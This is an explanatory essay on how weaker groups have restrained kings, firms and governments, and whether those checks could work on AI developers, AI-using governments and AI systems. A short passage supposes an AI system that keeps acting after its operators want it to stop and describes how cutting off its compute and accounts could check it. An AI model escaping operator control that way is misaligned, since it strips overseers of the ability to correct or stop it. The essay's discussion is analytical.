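# How weaker groups have checked stronger powers, and which of those checks could work on AI

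## What does it take for weaker groups to check a stronger power?

A check is an arrangement that lets a weaker party stop, punish or replace a stronger one, or make it bargain. The stronger party, or power holder, is any person, company, government or artificial intelligence (AI) system that can make many others act, or act on them without their consent. Checks matter most to people who have little power individually. Over about eight centuries, kings came under the law and working days got shorter, although no single subject or steelworker could have forced these changes.

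Constitutions and elections are two of the four checks that have done much to restrain stronger powers. Constitutions restrain rulers and officials by limiting each office and giving other offices, including the courts, the means to resist when someone oversteps. James Madison hoped that one official's ambition would then check another's. Elections restrain elected officials by giving voters a regular chance to remove them. Much of the effect comes before the vote, because politicians who must face voters have a reason to avoid angering them.

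Workers whom an employer could easily replace one at a time can restrain the employer by forming a union, bargaining as a group and striking if the employer refuses. Antitrust law restrains companies that dominate a market or conspire to fix prices. Government agencies, and in some countries private parties, can sue these companies, and a judge can block a merger, forbid a practice or order a company to split.

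All four checks developed to restrain people and organisations made up of people. Companies and governments now do some of their work through AI systems, which can act far faster than a court or a legislature and make decisions that outsiders often cannot understand. Whether the old checks would work on AI depends on why they worked where they did. Economists have argued for seventy years about one part of that problem, namely what happens when an organised group forms opposite a dominant firm.

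### Galbraith's countervailing power

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith named this kind of opposition "countervailing power" in his book *American Capitalism* (1952). In the chapter on the subject, which Galbraith (2001) reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, he complained that economists looked for restraint only in competition between firms on the same side of the market. A textile mill that overcharged, for example, would lose its customers to another mill. But by the middle of the twentieth century, a handful of giant firms dominated many American industries and had tacitly stopped competing on price. The textbook view implied that nothing then restrained these firms, yet their customers and workers did not seem to be wholly at their mercy. Galbraith argued that strong customers and strong suppliers, on the other side of the market, now restrained them.

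He thought that it developed on its own. People who deal with a firm that makes monopoly profits have reason to organise, both to defend themselves and to win a share of those profits. The second motive helped him explain where American unions were strong. They flourished in cars, steel and rubber, where employers had market power, and hardly existed in farming, where most employers had no monopoly profits for a union to share. He cited California as an exception that supported his explanation, because large farmers there had considerable power over their workers, and farm workers kept trying to organise.

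Galbraith worked out most fully the case of a large retail chain facing a large producer. A manufacturer that supplies a chain such as Sears plans its production, and sometimes its investment, around the chain's orders. The chain can threaten to make the goods itself, or offer all its business to one supplier in return for a lower price. More often, he observed, its buyers simply keep the supplier unsure what they will do. A supplier that loses the orders suffers "prompt and heavy loss", and the fear of that is enough to bring the price down.

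Galbraith also described where the idea fails. House builders were too small and numerous to bargain with the makers of building materials, who had market power. Car and oil companies escaped strong retailers by controlling their own distribution. Countervailing power also stops working when demand is very strong, because a seller with customers waiting doesn't need any one of them. In a 2001 note he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme", and Pressman (2024) traces how his views of economic power changed in later books.

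The best-known objection came early, in a 1954 article called *The Economist Plays with Blocs* by George Stigler, an economist who trusted competition much more than Galbraith did. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, cites it as the criticism of Galbraith's day. The objection is that two organised blocs may share the gains at everyone else's expense. The chain gets its discount but doesn't have to pass it on to shoppers.

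Alexander (2020) explains how this can happen in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which argues for vigorous antitrust enforcement. Suppose several manufacturers that buy a vital input from a monopolist combine into a single buying group. The monopolist can no longer dictate its price to them. But there are now two monopolies, one supplying the other, and together they earn the most if the final customer pays a monopoly price and they divide the profit. They need no agreement to see this, so American law against price-fixing conspiracies does not apply. Health insurance is one of her examples. Some studies link greater concentration among insurers to lower prices for hospital services, while others find that patients' premiums rose even though insurers paid hospitals and doctors less.

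Most formal models support Stigler's view. Gaudin (2017) found that when retailers become fewer and larger, they often get lower prices from suppliers but generally do not lower shop prices, because they also gain power over shoppers. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026) finds, in a model of supply chains, that consumers do worse when firms have market power over both their suppliers and their customers than when they have it over only one of them.

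*Downstream Competition and the Effects of Buyer Power* (Chen and Ding, 2013) presents a model in which the shop price falls as a large retailer's bargaining strength grows. This happens even when the retailer is a monopoly, and the fall is largest in that case. The result departs from a common theme in the earlier models it reviews, that shoppers gain from a strong retailer only if it faces competition from other retailers. In the basic version of Chen and Ding's model, the retailer pays the same wholesale price for every unit, so a lower wholesale price makes each extra sale more profitable and gives even a monopolist a reason to cut its price and sell more. A retailer that took its gains as a lump sum would have no such reason. Theory alone is unlikely to settle the matter because, as Snyder points out, economists have no single accepted model of bargaining between two powerful sides.

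Even Alexander, who opposes Galbraith's idea as a basis for antitrust policy, accepts that countervailing power reliably improves the position of those who exercise it. American lawmakers relied on that effect when they exempted unions and farm co-operatives from antitrust law, accepting less competition so that workers and family farmers could live better. So a weaker group can win concessions from a stronger party, but people outside the bargain cannot count on any benefit. A large corporate customer of an AI company, for example, might win a big discount and leave the public no safer. Alexander notes that consumers do gain when they are one of the two sides, but they almost never take that role. Her main exception is the federal government acting on their behalf.

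### Five conditions for a working check

The retail chain had five advantages that weaker groups often lack: leverage, coordination, information, enforcement, and a lag short enough for the check to matter. This list is useful for comparing checks as different as a strike and a lawsuit, but it is not an established theory.

Leverage is what the stronger party loses if the weaker one withholds its work, money, obedience or votes. Being large is not enough to give a group leverage. Snyder reports studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed with one another. A large buyer with only one possible supplier can threaten to leave, but it cannot buy elsewhere. The stronger party can also reduce the weaker one's leverage by finding a substitute for what it provides, as an employer does when it automates a job.

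Leverage is of little use without coordination, which means that enough members of the weaker group act at once, each expecting the others to act. This is a problem for a retail chain's millions of shoppers, but hardly one for the chain itself, where a few professional buyers decide for the whole company. Galbraith noted that shoppers in Scandinavia solved it by forming consumer co-operatives, which bought on their behalf and challenged the cartels.

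Law can make coordination easier. The Forge, a publication for community and labour organisers, gives two American examples. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected union organising, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 gave organisers a target by obliging banks to serve local communities. Both laws helped people to organise rather than giving them power directly. In OnLabor's *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs argue that law should help poorer people to organise as tenants, debtors and welfare recipients as well as workers. But Sachs and Andrias (2024) concede in *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing* that it takes organised power to pass such laws in the first place.

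People must also know what the power holder did before they can object to it. A retail chain's buyer can see the supplier's price. But someone whose loan application a computer rejected may not know that a computer made the decision, why it did so, or whether it treated thousands of others the same way. Without that information, applicants cannot find one another, and a court has little to examine.

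Enforcement requires someone able and willing to make the stronger party comply. A retail chain enforces its own terms by moving its orders to another supplier. Most weaker groups instead depend on a regulator with a budget, a judge, or officials who will carry out the judge's order against someone more powerful than themselves.

The last condition concerns the lag, which is the time between an act by the power holder and the moment a check takes effect. Galbraith's chapter describes a lag that ruined a check. American steel and cement companies used a shared pricing formula, the basing-point system, which let every firm work out the approved price at any place of delivery and so discouraged price-cutting. The government attacked the system late in the Depression, when customers were scarce and the formula was keeping prices up. The courts abolished it in April 1948. By then the companies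 could barely meet demand and no firm was tempted to cut prices, so the ruling changed little.

### When a power holder gives way

A simple rule shows how some of these conditions combine. Let p be the chance that enough people act together, L the power holder's loss if they do, and C the cost of conceding what they want. The power holder concedes when

p × L > C

Suppose L is $100 million, C is $30 million and p is 0.4. Refusing carries an expected loss of 0.4 × $100 million = $40 million, while conceding costs $30 million, so the power holder gives way. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real dispute.

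With these values of L and C, the break-even point is p = 30/100, or 0.3. The weaker group can succeed even if it is unlikely to act together, as long as the power holder believes the chance is above 30%. This is why Galbraith's retail buyers got results by keeping their suppliers uncertain. A power holder can fight back by lowering p or L. If it spreads enough distrust among the group to lower p to 0.25, its expected loss falls to 25 and it can refuse. If it builds up stocks so that it would lose only 60 in a stoppage, its expected loss is 24 even at p = 0.4, and it can also refuse.

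People who cannot see a harm will not act against it, so poor information lowers p. A penalty counts for less in L if it arrives after the power holder has taken its profit and moved on. If nobody can hold the power holder to its promise, it loses almost nothing by promising, so C is close to zero and it will concede readily but deliver little. A quick concession may therefore be a sign of a weak check.

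The rule assumes that the power holder weighs its losses calmly, but pride or conviction may lead it to fight even when it would lose less by giving way. The rule also treats each dispute as the only one, although giving way once can invite further demands. Galbraith observed that suppliers who yielded to their largest customers often had to make partial concessions to smaller ones. The rule also leaves out who ends up paying for the concession, which was Stigler's point. And it fits bargaining better than removal from office, since voters can turn out a president without his agreement.

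### Three kinds of AI power holder

"AI power" can refer to three things. The first is a company that uses AI, for instance to set prices or screen job applicants, or that develops and sells AI models. The second is a government that uses AI, for instance to decide who receives a benefit or to watch a population. The third is an AI system that its operators no longer control, meaning that it keeps acting when they want it to stop, or acts in ways they did not authorise and cannot prevent.

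The law can put pressure on a company in many ways. A company's owners lose money when a court fines it, its directors may be personally liable, and a court can reach its offices, bank accounts and data centres. Its staff can also walk out, and its customers can leave. The sum above applies in the ordinary way, because people can estimate the company's L and its management can decide to concede.

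Voters can remove a government's officials, prosecutors can charge them, and in many countries a legislature must approve the government's budget. But unlike a company, a government commands the police and other officials who would have to enforce a judgment against it, so enforcement depends on whether some of them will obey a court rather than their superiors. If AI systems take over the work of those officials, fewer people will be able to refuse their superiors' orders.

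An AI system outside its operators' control has no shareholders and no term of office. It cannot legally own property, so a fine would have no effect on it, and no court can put it on trial. It might respond to threats or offers, but it may not weigh them as a firm would. The law still applies to the company that built it and the person who started it. The prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful beforehand, but suing them does not stop a system that is already running.

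Such a system does need computing power, electricity, network connections and accounts on other people's services. Companies and governments own these, and their staff can cut the system off if they notice in time and know which machines to disconnect.

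## How did constitutions come to bind rulers, and do they bind AI companies?

In June 1215 King John of England, facing an armed revolt, met his barons at Runnymede and agreed to a long list of promises, later called Magna Carta. He promised, for example, not to imprison free men without a lawful judgment or levy certain taxes without the kingdom's consent. The barons did not trust him to keep his word, so in clause 61 they tried to give themselves a way to enforce it.

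The barons were to choose twenty-five of their number as guardians of the charter. Complaints against the king or his officials would go to four of them, who would ask the king to put the matter right within forty days. If he did not, the four would take the complaint to the others, and the twenty-five could then lead the whole country in seizing the king's castles, lands and goods until he made amends. They could not harm the king, the queen or their children, and afterwards everyone had to obey him as before. Any of John's subjects could swear to help, and John agreed to order the unwilling to do so.

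Clause 61 gave the barons a way to hear of abuses, a short deadline and an oath to bring people together, but its weak point was enforcement. If the king refused to give up a castle, the barons had to besiege him, so every use of the clause risked civil war. There was also no neutral judge, because the twenty-five, mostly John's enemies, decided both whether he had broken the charter and whether he had made amends. John appealed to Pope Innocent III, his feudal overlord, who annulled the charter on 24 August, ten weeks after Runnymede. By the autumn the two sides were at war, and the rebels offered the crown to the heir to the French throne.

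John died in October 1216. The regents for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter within weeks to win back support, but left out clause 61, and no later king restored it. Kings kept confirming the rest, often because they needed money. In 1225, for instance, Henry reissued the charter in return for a tax. Subjects could refuse a tax much more easily than they could besiege a castle, and they could use that threat again and again.

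### Parliament takes control of the money

By the early seventeenth century Parliament could refuse new taxes, but the Stuart kings kept finding ways to raise money without its consent. North and Weingast (1989) describe several in *Constitutions and Commitment*. One was the forced loan. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders "renew" the loan year after year. They got their money back in 1628. The crown also sold monopolies, and in 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

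Much of this was illegal, or close to it. The courts had ruled against the sale of monopolies in 1601, and Parliament had passed a statute against it in 1624. But the king appointed the judges and dismissed those who ruled against him, including two chief justices. He could also move a dispute to the Star Chamber, a court he controlled. As long as he did not depend on Parliament for money, written law did little to stop him.

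A civil war, a republic and a restored monarchy failed to settle the matter. Then in 1688 James II fled the country, and Parliament gave the crown to William III and Mary II on new terms. Only Parliament could now raise taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit how the government spent them. Kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast argue that these terms lasted because they were self-enforcing, meaning each side had a reason to keep them after agreeing to them. Parliament had by then removed two kings, so William had to take the threat seriously. He also gained from the deal, because Parliament voted him enough money to fight a major war against France.

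North and Weingast conclude from lenders' behaviour that they had come to trust the government to repay. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, when it roughly equalled the country's annual output. Such a sharp rise in borrowing would normally push up the interest rate. Yet the government paid 14 per cent on a long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 per cent later in that decade, and 3 per cent in 1731.

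Other economic historians doubt that the constitution deserves the credit. Gregory Clark (1996) found no break after 1688 in the returns on private investments such as land, which suggests that English property was already fairly safe. In *Constitutions and commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh (2002) found that interest rates on British debt stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and rose and fell with political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, so part of the fall may have been unrelated to Parliament. In another version of the paper, they report that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain increased in the decades after the Revolution.

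A check on a ruler protects the people who control it, and creditors may not be among them. David Stasavage points out that most members of Parliament were landowners, whose land taxes helped to service the debt, and some of them would have gained from a default. In *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002), he argues that they protected lenders because financiers belonged to the Whig party, a coalition that also included many landowners and voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. Lenders' confidence varied with the Whigs' hold on power. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007), he dates the real consolidation of public credit to 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began. He also notes that one proposal to limit the French monarchy in 1715 was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

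Cox (2012) makes the strongest case for 1688 as a turning point in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, though he claims less than North and Weingast did. He argues that the main change was in Parliament's power over the king, especially its new habit of granting taxes for short periods. Charles II and James II had both received the customs revenue for life. William got it for six months, then another six, then for terms of one, four and five years, so he had to make a new deal each time a grant was about to expire.

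Cox measures how much this strengthened Parliament. Suppose a king has permanent revenue P each year and further revenue T that Parliament can end in n years, and that he discounts future money at a rate r. The threat to end T, as a share of his annual revenue, is worth

T × (1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could cut off the other £2.21 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threat to cut it off was worth 2.21 / 1.1 = £2.01 million, or 69 per cent of their revenue. For James II the figure was 7 per cent, so Parliament's leverage had grown roughly tenfold. Parliament also became more willing to vote taxes once it could take them back, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their 1665–1685 average.

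### Why one group stands aside

William needed Parliament because he needed money, but that does not explain what stops a ruler with soldiers from taking what he wants by force, or why people so often let him. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) models this problem as a game between one ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can stay in power with the support of either group, but falls if both resist him.

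Suppose, for illustration, that when the ruler behaves well, he gets 2 and each group gets 8. If he successfully abuses a group, he takes 6 from it. Each group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If the ruler abuses A, there are four possible results.

| | B resists | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 | Ruler 8, A 1, B 8 |
| **A gives in** | Ruler 8, A 2, B 7 | Ruler 8, A 2, B 8 |

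B has no quarrel with the ruler this year, so it gets 8 by standing aside and 7 by resisting, whatever A does. A can work this out, and it gives in because that leaves it with 2, while resisting alone would leave it with 1. The ruler gets 8 instead of 2, even though the two groups together could have removed him.

B may think differently if the game repeats every year, because the ruler might choose B as his next victim. Suppose A will refuse to help B in future unless B helps now. Let d be the value that B places today on one unit it will receive next year. By standing aside, B saves 1 now but could lose 6 every year from then on. It does better to resist when

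6 × d / (1 − d) > 1

which is true for any d above 1/7. B doesn't need to care very much about the future to come to A's aid.

The bad outcome can also last. If A expects B to stand aside every year, A will keep giving in, and the ruler will keep abusing A. The ruler can make this arrangement more secure by giving B some of the proceeds. Whether citizens have a limited ruler or a predatory one depends on what each group expects of the other and whether they agree on what counts as abuse. Groups with different interests and religions often don't agree. A written rule can help by marking in advance the point at which both should resist.

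The rule must be clear enough for both groups to see when the ruler has broken it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A breach of that rule was easy to see, whereas a promise to govern "reasonably" would have given no clear sign of when the king had broken it. Cox notes that a king who planned to coerce Parliament would now have to break the law early, which gave his opponents more time to coordinate.

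The events before 1688 fit the game well. In the 1680s the crown issued new charters to many boroughs, which shut its Whig opponents out of Parliament. North and Weingast report that boroughs with new charters elected 104 members in the middle of the decade, only one of them a Whig. The king's supporters mostly let this happen. Then James II turned on them too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him.

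The game treats each group as one person who makes one decision, but a million people have trouble acting together even when all of them are angry. It also assumes that citizens already share a rule. Citizens have the most difficulty agreeing on one when they are deeply divided, which is also when a ruler can most easily set them against each other.

### Madison's answer to parchment barriers

James Madison did not trust written limits on their own. In *Federalist* 48, one of the newspaper essays he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to defend the proposed US Constitution, he called them "parchment barriers". The state constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania already limited lawmakers, governors and judges to their own work, but the legislatures had ignored those limits. A council that Pennsylvania set up to look for violations had found many.

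Madison's remedy in *Federalist* 51, also published in February 1788, was to give officials both a motive and the means to resist one another. The president could veto laws, so he did not have to rely on Congress to respect his office. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it divided into two chambers elected in different ways. Judges would hold office for life, so they would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. The states and the federal government would watch each other. Madison also hoped that a large country would contain so many different interests and religions that a majority could rarely unite to oppress the rest.

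Madison's system goes further than clause 61, which let one side in a quarrel attack the other. An official who stays within it has ordinary work to do and loses something specific if another branch takes that work over. He can defend his office with a veto or a judgment, without starting a war.

But the plan depends on officials caring about the power of their office. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that they often care more about their party. A member of Congress from the president's party may gain more from his success than from defending Congress against him, and so belongs to group B in Weingast's terms. When one party holds both branches, much of the resistance that Madison expected disappears.

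### Which constitutional promises governments keep

Madison at first saw little use in a bill of rights because he distrusted "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only on paper. In 1789 he proposed one anyway, telling Congress that independent courts would see themselves as its guardians. Most countries have since written long lists of rights into their constitutions, so researchers can now study whether governments with a given written right behave better than governments without it.

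In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used data from 186 countries to test whether countries respect political rights better when their constitutions include them. Countries tended to do so for rights that people exercise mainly through organisations, such as freedom of religion and the right to form unions or political parties. Chilton and Versteeg found no such link for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free expression and free movement.

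They attribute the difference to who can object. A church or a union has staff, money, lawyers and members it can call on to protest, as well as a strong interest in its own survival. If a government bans it, the organisation can point to the constitution, and everyone concerned knows about the ban. A person the police stop from speaking often has none of these things. Organisations solve the problem of getting a group's members to act together, which Weingast's game leaves out.

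The finding is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. A country with strong unions is more likely both to put union rights in its constitution and to respect them. Chilton and Versteeg returned to the question in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), with case studies of countries including Russia, Tunisia and Myanmar. They argue that organisations can slow down a determined government and make repression harder, but they do not claim that organisations can stop it.

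Constitutions also have to last long enough to be worth defending. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected national constitutions written since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and found that a typical one lasts about nineteen years. The American one has lasted far longer. They found that constitutions last longer when more groups take part in writing them, when amendment is fairly easy, and when the text is detailed. The last result is surprising, since people often praise the American text for its brevity. One explanation is that groups that have bargained over the details have more to lose if the constitution is replaced. But a constitution can last without being obeyed, because a dictator has little need to replace a text he can ignore.

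### Why constitutions mostly leave AI companies alone

The US Constitution mostly binds governments. The First Amendment restrains Congress, and courts have extended it to the states and to officials of every kind, but a private company can generally restrict speech on its own service. An AI company that closes a customer's account because it dislikes his opinions does not violate his First Amendment rights. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, is a rare provision that binds private people directly.

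Courts have made a few exceptions for companies that act like governments. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) the US Supreme Court held that a company that owned an entire town could not ban the distribution of religious literature on its streets. The court has kept this exception narrow. In 2019 it refused to apply the First Amendment to a private organisation that ran New York's public-access television channels. By contrast, South Africa's 1996 constitution lets courts apply its bill of rights to private people and companies where the right is suitable.

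The constitution still applies to a government that uses AI. An agency that cuts off someone's benefits owes that person the same legal protection whether an official or a computer program made the decision. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, think this is not enough, because people can usually object only after they have been harmed. They want legislatures to authorise such systems before agencies use them, and local bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils to have the right to refuse them. They would also let individuals resist a system that intrudes on their conscience, without having to prove harm first. Their proposal resembles Madison's in giving many bodies a veto. It would affect a company that supplies software to a welfare office but do little about one that sells the same software to a bank.

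### The constitutions that companies write for their models

In January 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a long, revised version of what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its model, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec.

Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution who has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content decisions, responded within a week. In a post excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, he called Anthropic's document thoughtful but said it was "enlightened absolutism, written down" rather than a constitution. He argued that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and could rewrite it at any time, and that nobody outside the company can act if Anthropic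 abandons its principles.

AI companies partly resemble the Stuarts, who made rules by proclamation and had their own court to interpret them. But a company's published text may still serve partly as the clear rule in Weingast's game. Customers, employees and journalists can compare what the company promised with what it did, and complain about the same broken promise at the same time. Whether that matters depends on what the company would lose if they acted.

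Anthropic has answers to part of this criticism. It concedes in its document that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and explains that it mainly means what "constitutes" Claude, the model's basic character. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. And in 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI model should follow, and trained an experimental model on the results.

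None of these efforts gives an outsider the final say. Anthropic decides what to do with the public's suggestions and how to train Claude, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust comes closer to Madison's idea than the document does, because the trustees have a distinct job and a power of their own. But they have not yet shown whether they would use that power against management in a serious dispute.

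In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger gives Facebook's Oversight Board as an example of how such a dispute can end. Facebook created the board in 2020 to rule on content decisions and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. The company had decided what the board could review and had not given it a veto over changes to the rules.

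Stanger argues more broadly that the design of AI systems already functions as a constitution, whatever a company publishes. The same firm trains a model, owns the computers it runs on and sets the terms of access. Its customers build up months of conversations and corrections that they cannot take to a competitor. She proposes four remedies. Users would have to identify themselves only to use the most dangerous capabilities. Operators would have to prove what their machines are running without reading what users do on them. Local institutions such as public libraries would run many of the systems, linked by open standards. People could move their accumulated history to another provider, as they can already move a telephone number.

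The last proposal would increase users' leverage the most, because it would make leaving easier. Stanger somewhat overstates how trapped users are. People already use several AI models, and she mentions laptops due in late 2026 that can run quite powerful ones. She replies that a model running on someone's own machine may still follow permissions that the maker can change. That is true of many products, but less so of a model whose files the user can download and alter.

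Being able to leave also doesn't help people who were never the AI company's customers, such as the rejected loan applicant in the previous section. She needs a law that covers the bank, and somebody to enforce it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Constitution rarely restrains companies, but it often protects them from the government. Anthropic tested that protection in 2026. It had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

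On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in its work.

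Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her covered sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract's limits in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to reports cited by The Vanguard USA in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

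On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. A commander might have the same worry about soldiers who can refuse orders. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI policy.

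Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that Congress had passed the law to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally treated as a national security threat. Her objection is easier to accept than the broader claim that the government should have to buy a product on the seller's terms. Any customer may turn down a tool that will not do the job, but far fewer can forbid thousands of other companies to use it when working for that customer.

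The courts gave Anthropic a hearing, and one ruled against an administration that had publicly attacked the company. A London merchant could not have expected as much from the Star Chamber. But the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force, and the department's 180 days had run out about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to fight, since it could pay for two lawsuits and others filed fifteen briefs in the Washington case. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's findings, because an organisation was defending its own interests. The Americans whom mass surveillance would affect were not parties to the contract and could not insist that Anthropic keep its limits. They have to rely on Congress and on their constitutional rights against the government.

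On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full appeals court. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. The legal writer Samuel Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

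## When do elections restrain the people who hold power?

An election can remove a government from office, which a defeat in court usually does not do. The fear of removal can restrain officials even before the vote.

The effect of this fear is hard to measure because it consists of things that officials decide not to do. But Brazil's mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so researchers can compare first-term mayors, who can run again, with second-term mayors, who cannot. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used federal audits to make this comparison. They found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less of the federal money they handled. The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan allowed for second-term mayors' greater experience.

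A rule like the earlier one for concessions shows when this fear works. Let g be a politician's chance of re-election if he behaves well, b his chance if he abuses his office, V the value he puts on another term, and G what he would gain from the abuse. He behaves well when

(g − b) × V > G

Suppose another term is worth V = 10 to a politician and the abuse is worth 1. If good behaviour raises his chance of re-election from 40 to 60 per cent, the abuse would reduce his expected benefit from re-election by 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is more than he would gain from it, so he behaves. For a mayor who cannot run again, V is zero. Voters' anger restrains a politician only if it depends on what he did. A politician in a very safe seat may win 95 per cent of the time whatever he does, and one who is sure to lose also has little reason to behave. Rulers who rig elections can hold them for decades without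 fear of losing.

### Why did elites share the vote?

In 1830 only a few per cent of the British population could vote. Parliament widened the electorate to about 800,000 in 1832 and about 2.5 million in 1867, though existing voters might have kept the privilege to themselves. In the best-known explanation, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites feared revolution and gave people the vote because people would not believe any smaller promise.

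In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that is usually too scattered to revolt. Occasionally a slump or a lost war brings the poor together, and for a while they could overthrow the elite. The elite can calm them by taxing itself and giving them the money. It can also promise to do the same every year, but it has no reason to pay once the poor have dispersed. King John's barons faced the same problem with the promises he made while they were in arms. Granting the vote is more credible than promising future payments because the vote outlasts the emergency, so the poor can tax the rich in quiet years too.

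Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the elite pays 10 in any year when it faces a revolt and nothing in other years. A revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and people value a payment next year at 90 per cent of the same payment now. In a year of unrest, the elite's concessions are worth

10 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 19

With the vote, people receive 10 every year, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If a revolution would be worth 50 to them, they will reject the concessions and accept the vote.

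Oddly, this calculation implies that a group that can threaten the elite only occasionally has the most reason to demand a lasting share of power while it can. If a revolt is instead possible in five years out of ten, the concessions are worth 55, and the elite can keep the peace without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's strong and permanently organised socialist movement won a welfare state decades before full democracy.

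Events in Britain fit the theory fairly well. When the House of Lords rejected the reform bill in October 1831, rioters burned Nottingham Castle and much of central Bristol. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform came a year after crowds tore down the railings of Hyde Park during a banned demonstration for the vote. But the 1832 act extended the vote mainly to shopkeepers and other property holders, who were mostly not the people who had frightened the elite. Two years later, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

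Even those who did gain the vote could not always use it freely. Until 1872 British voters declared their choice in public, where a landlord or an employer could hear it. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson report in *Land and Power* (2008) that right-wing parties in Chile did much better where many workers lived on a landowner's estate. This advantage largely disappeared after Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958 and landowners could no longer see how their workers voted.

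It is hard to test whether fear caused reform, because something else, such as the growth of cities, may have caused both unrest and reform. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen addressed this problem in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) by looking at revolutions in neighbouring countries, which a government's own plans for reform could not have caused. Using two samples of countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that governments were more likely to widen the vote after revolutionary events nearby. This is not quite proof that fear caused reform, because a revolution abroad may also spread ideas. Aidt and Raphaël Franck came closer to proof in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They mapped the Swing riots, in which English farm workers broke machines and burned hayricks in 1830 and 1831, and found that constituencies with more riots within ten kilometres elected more supporters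 of reform in 1831.

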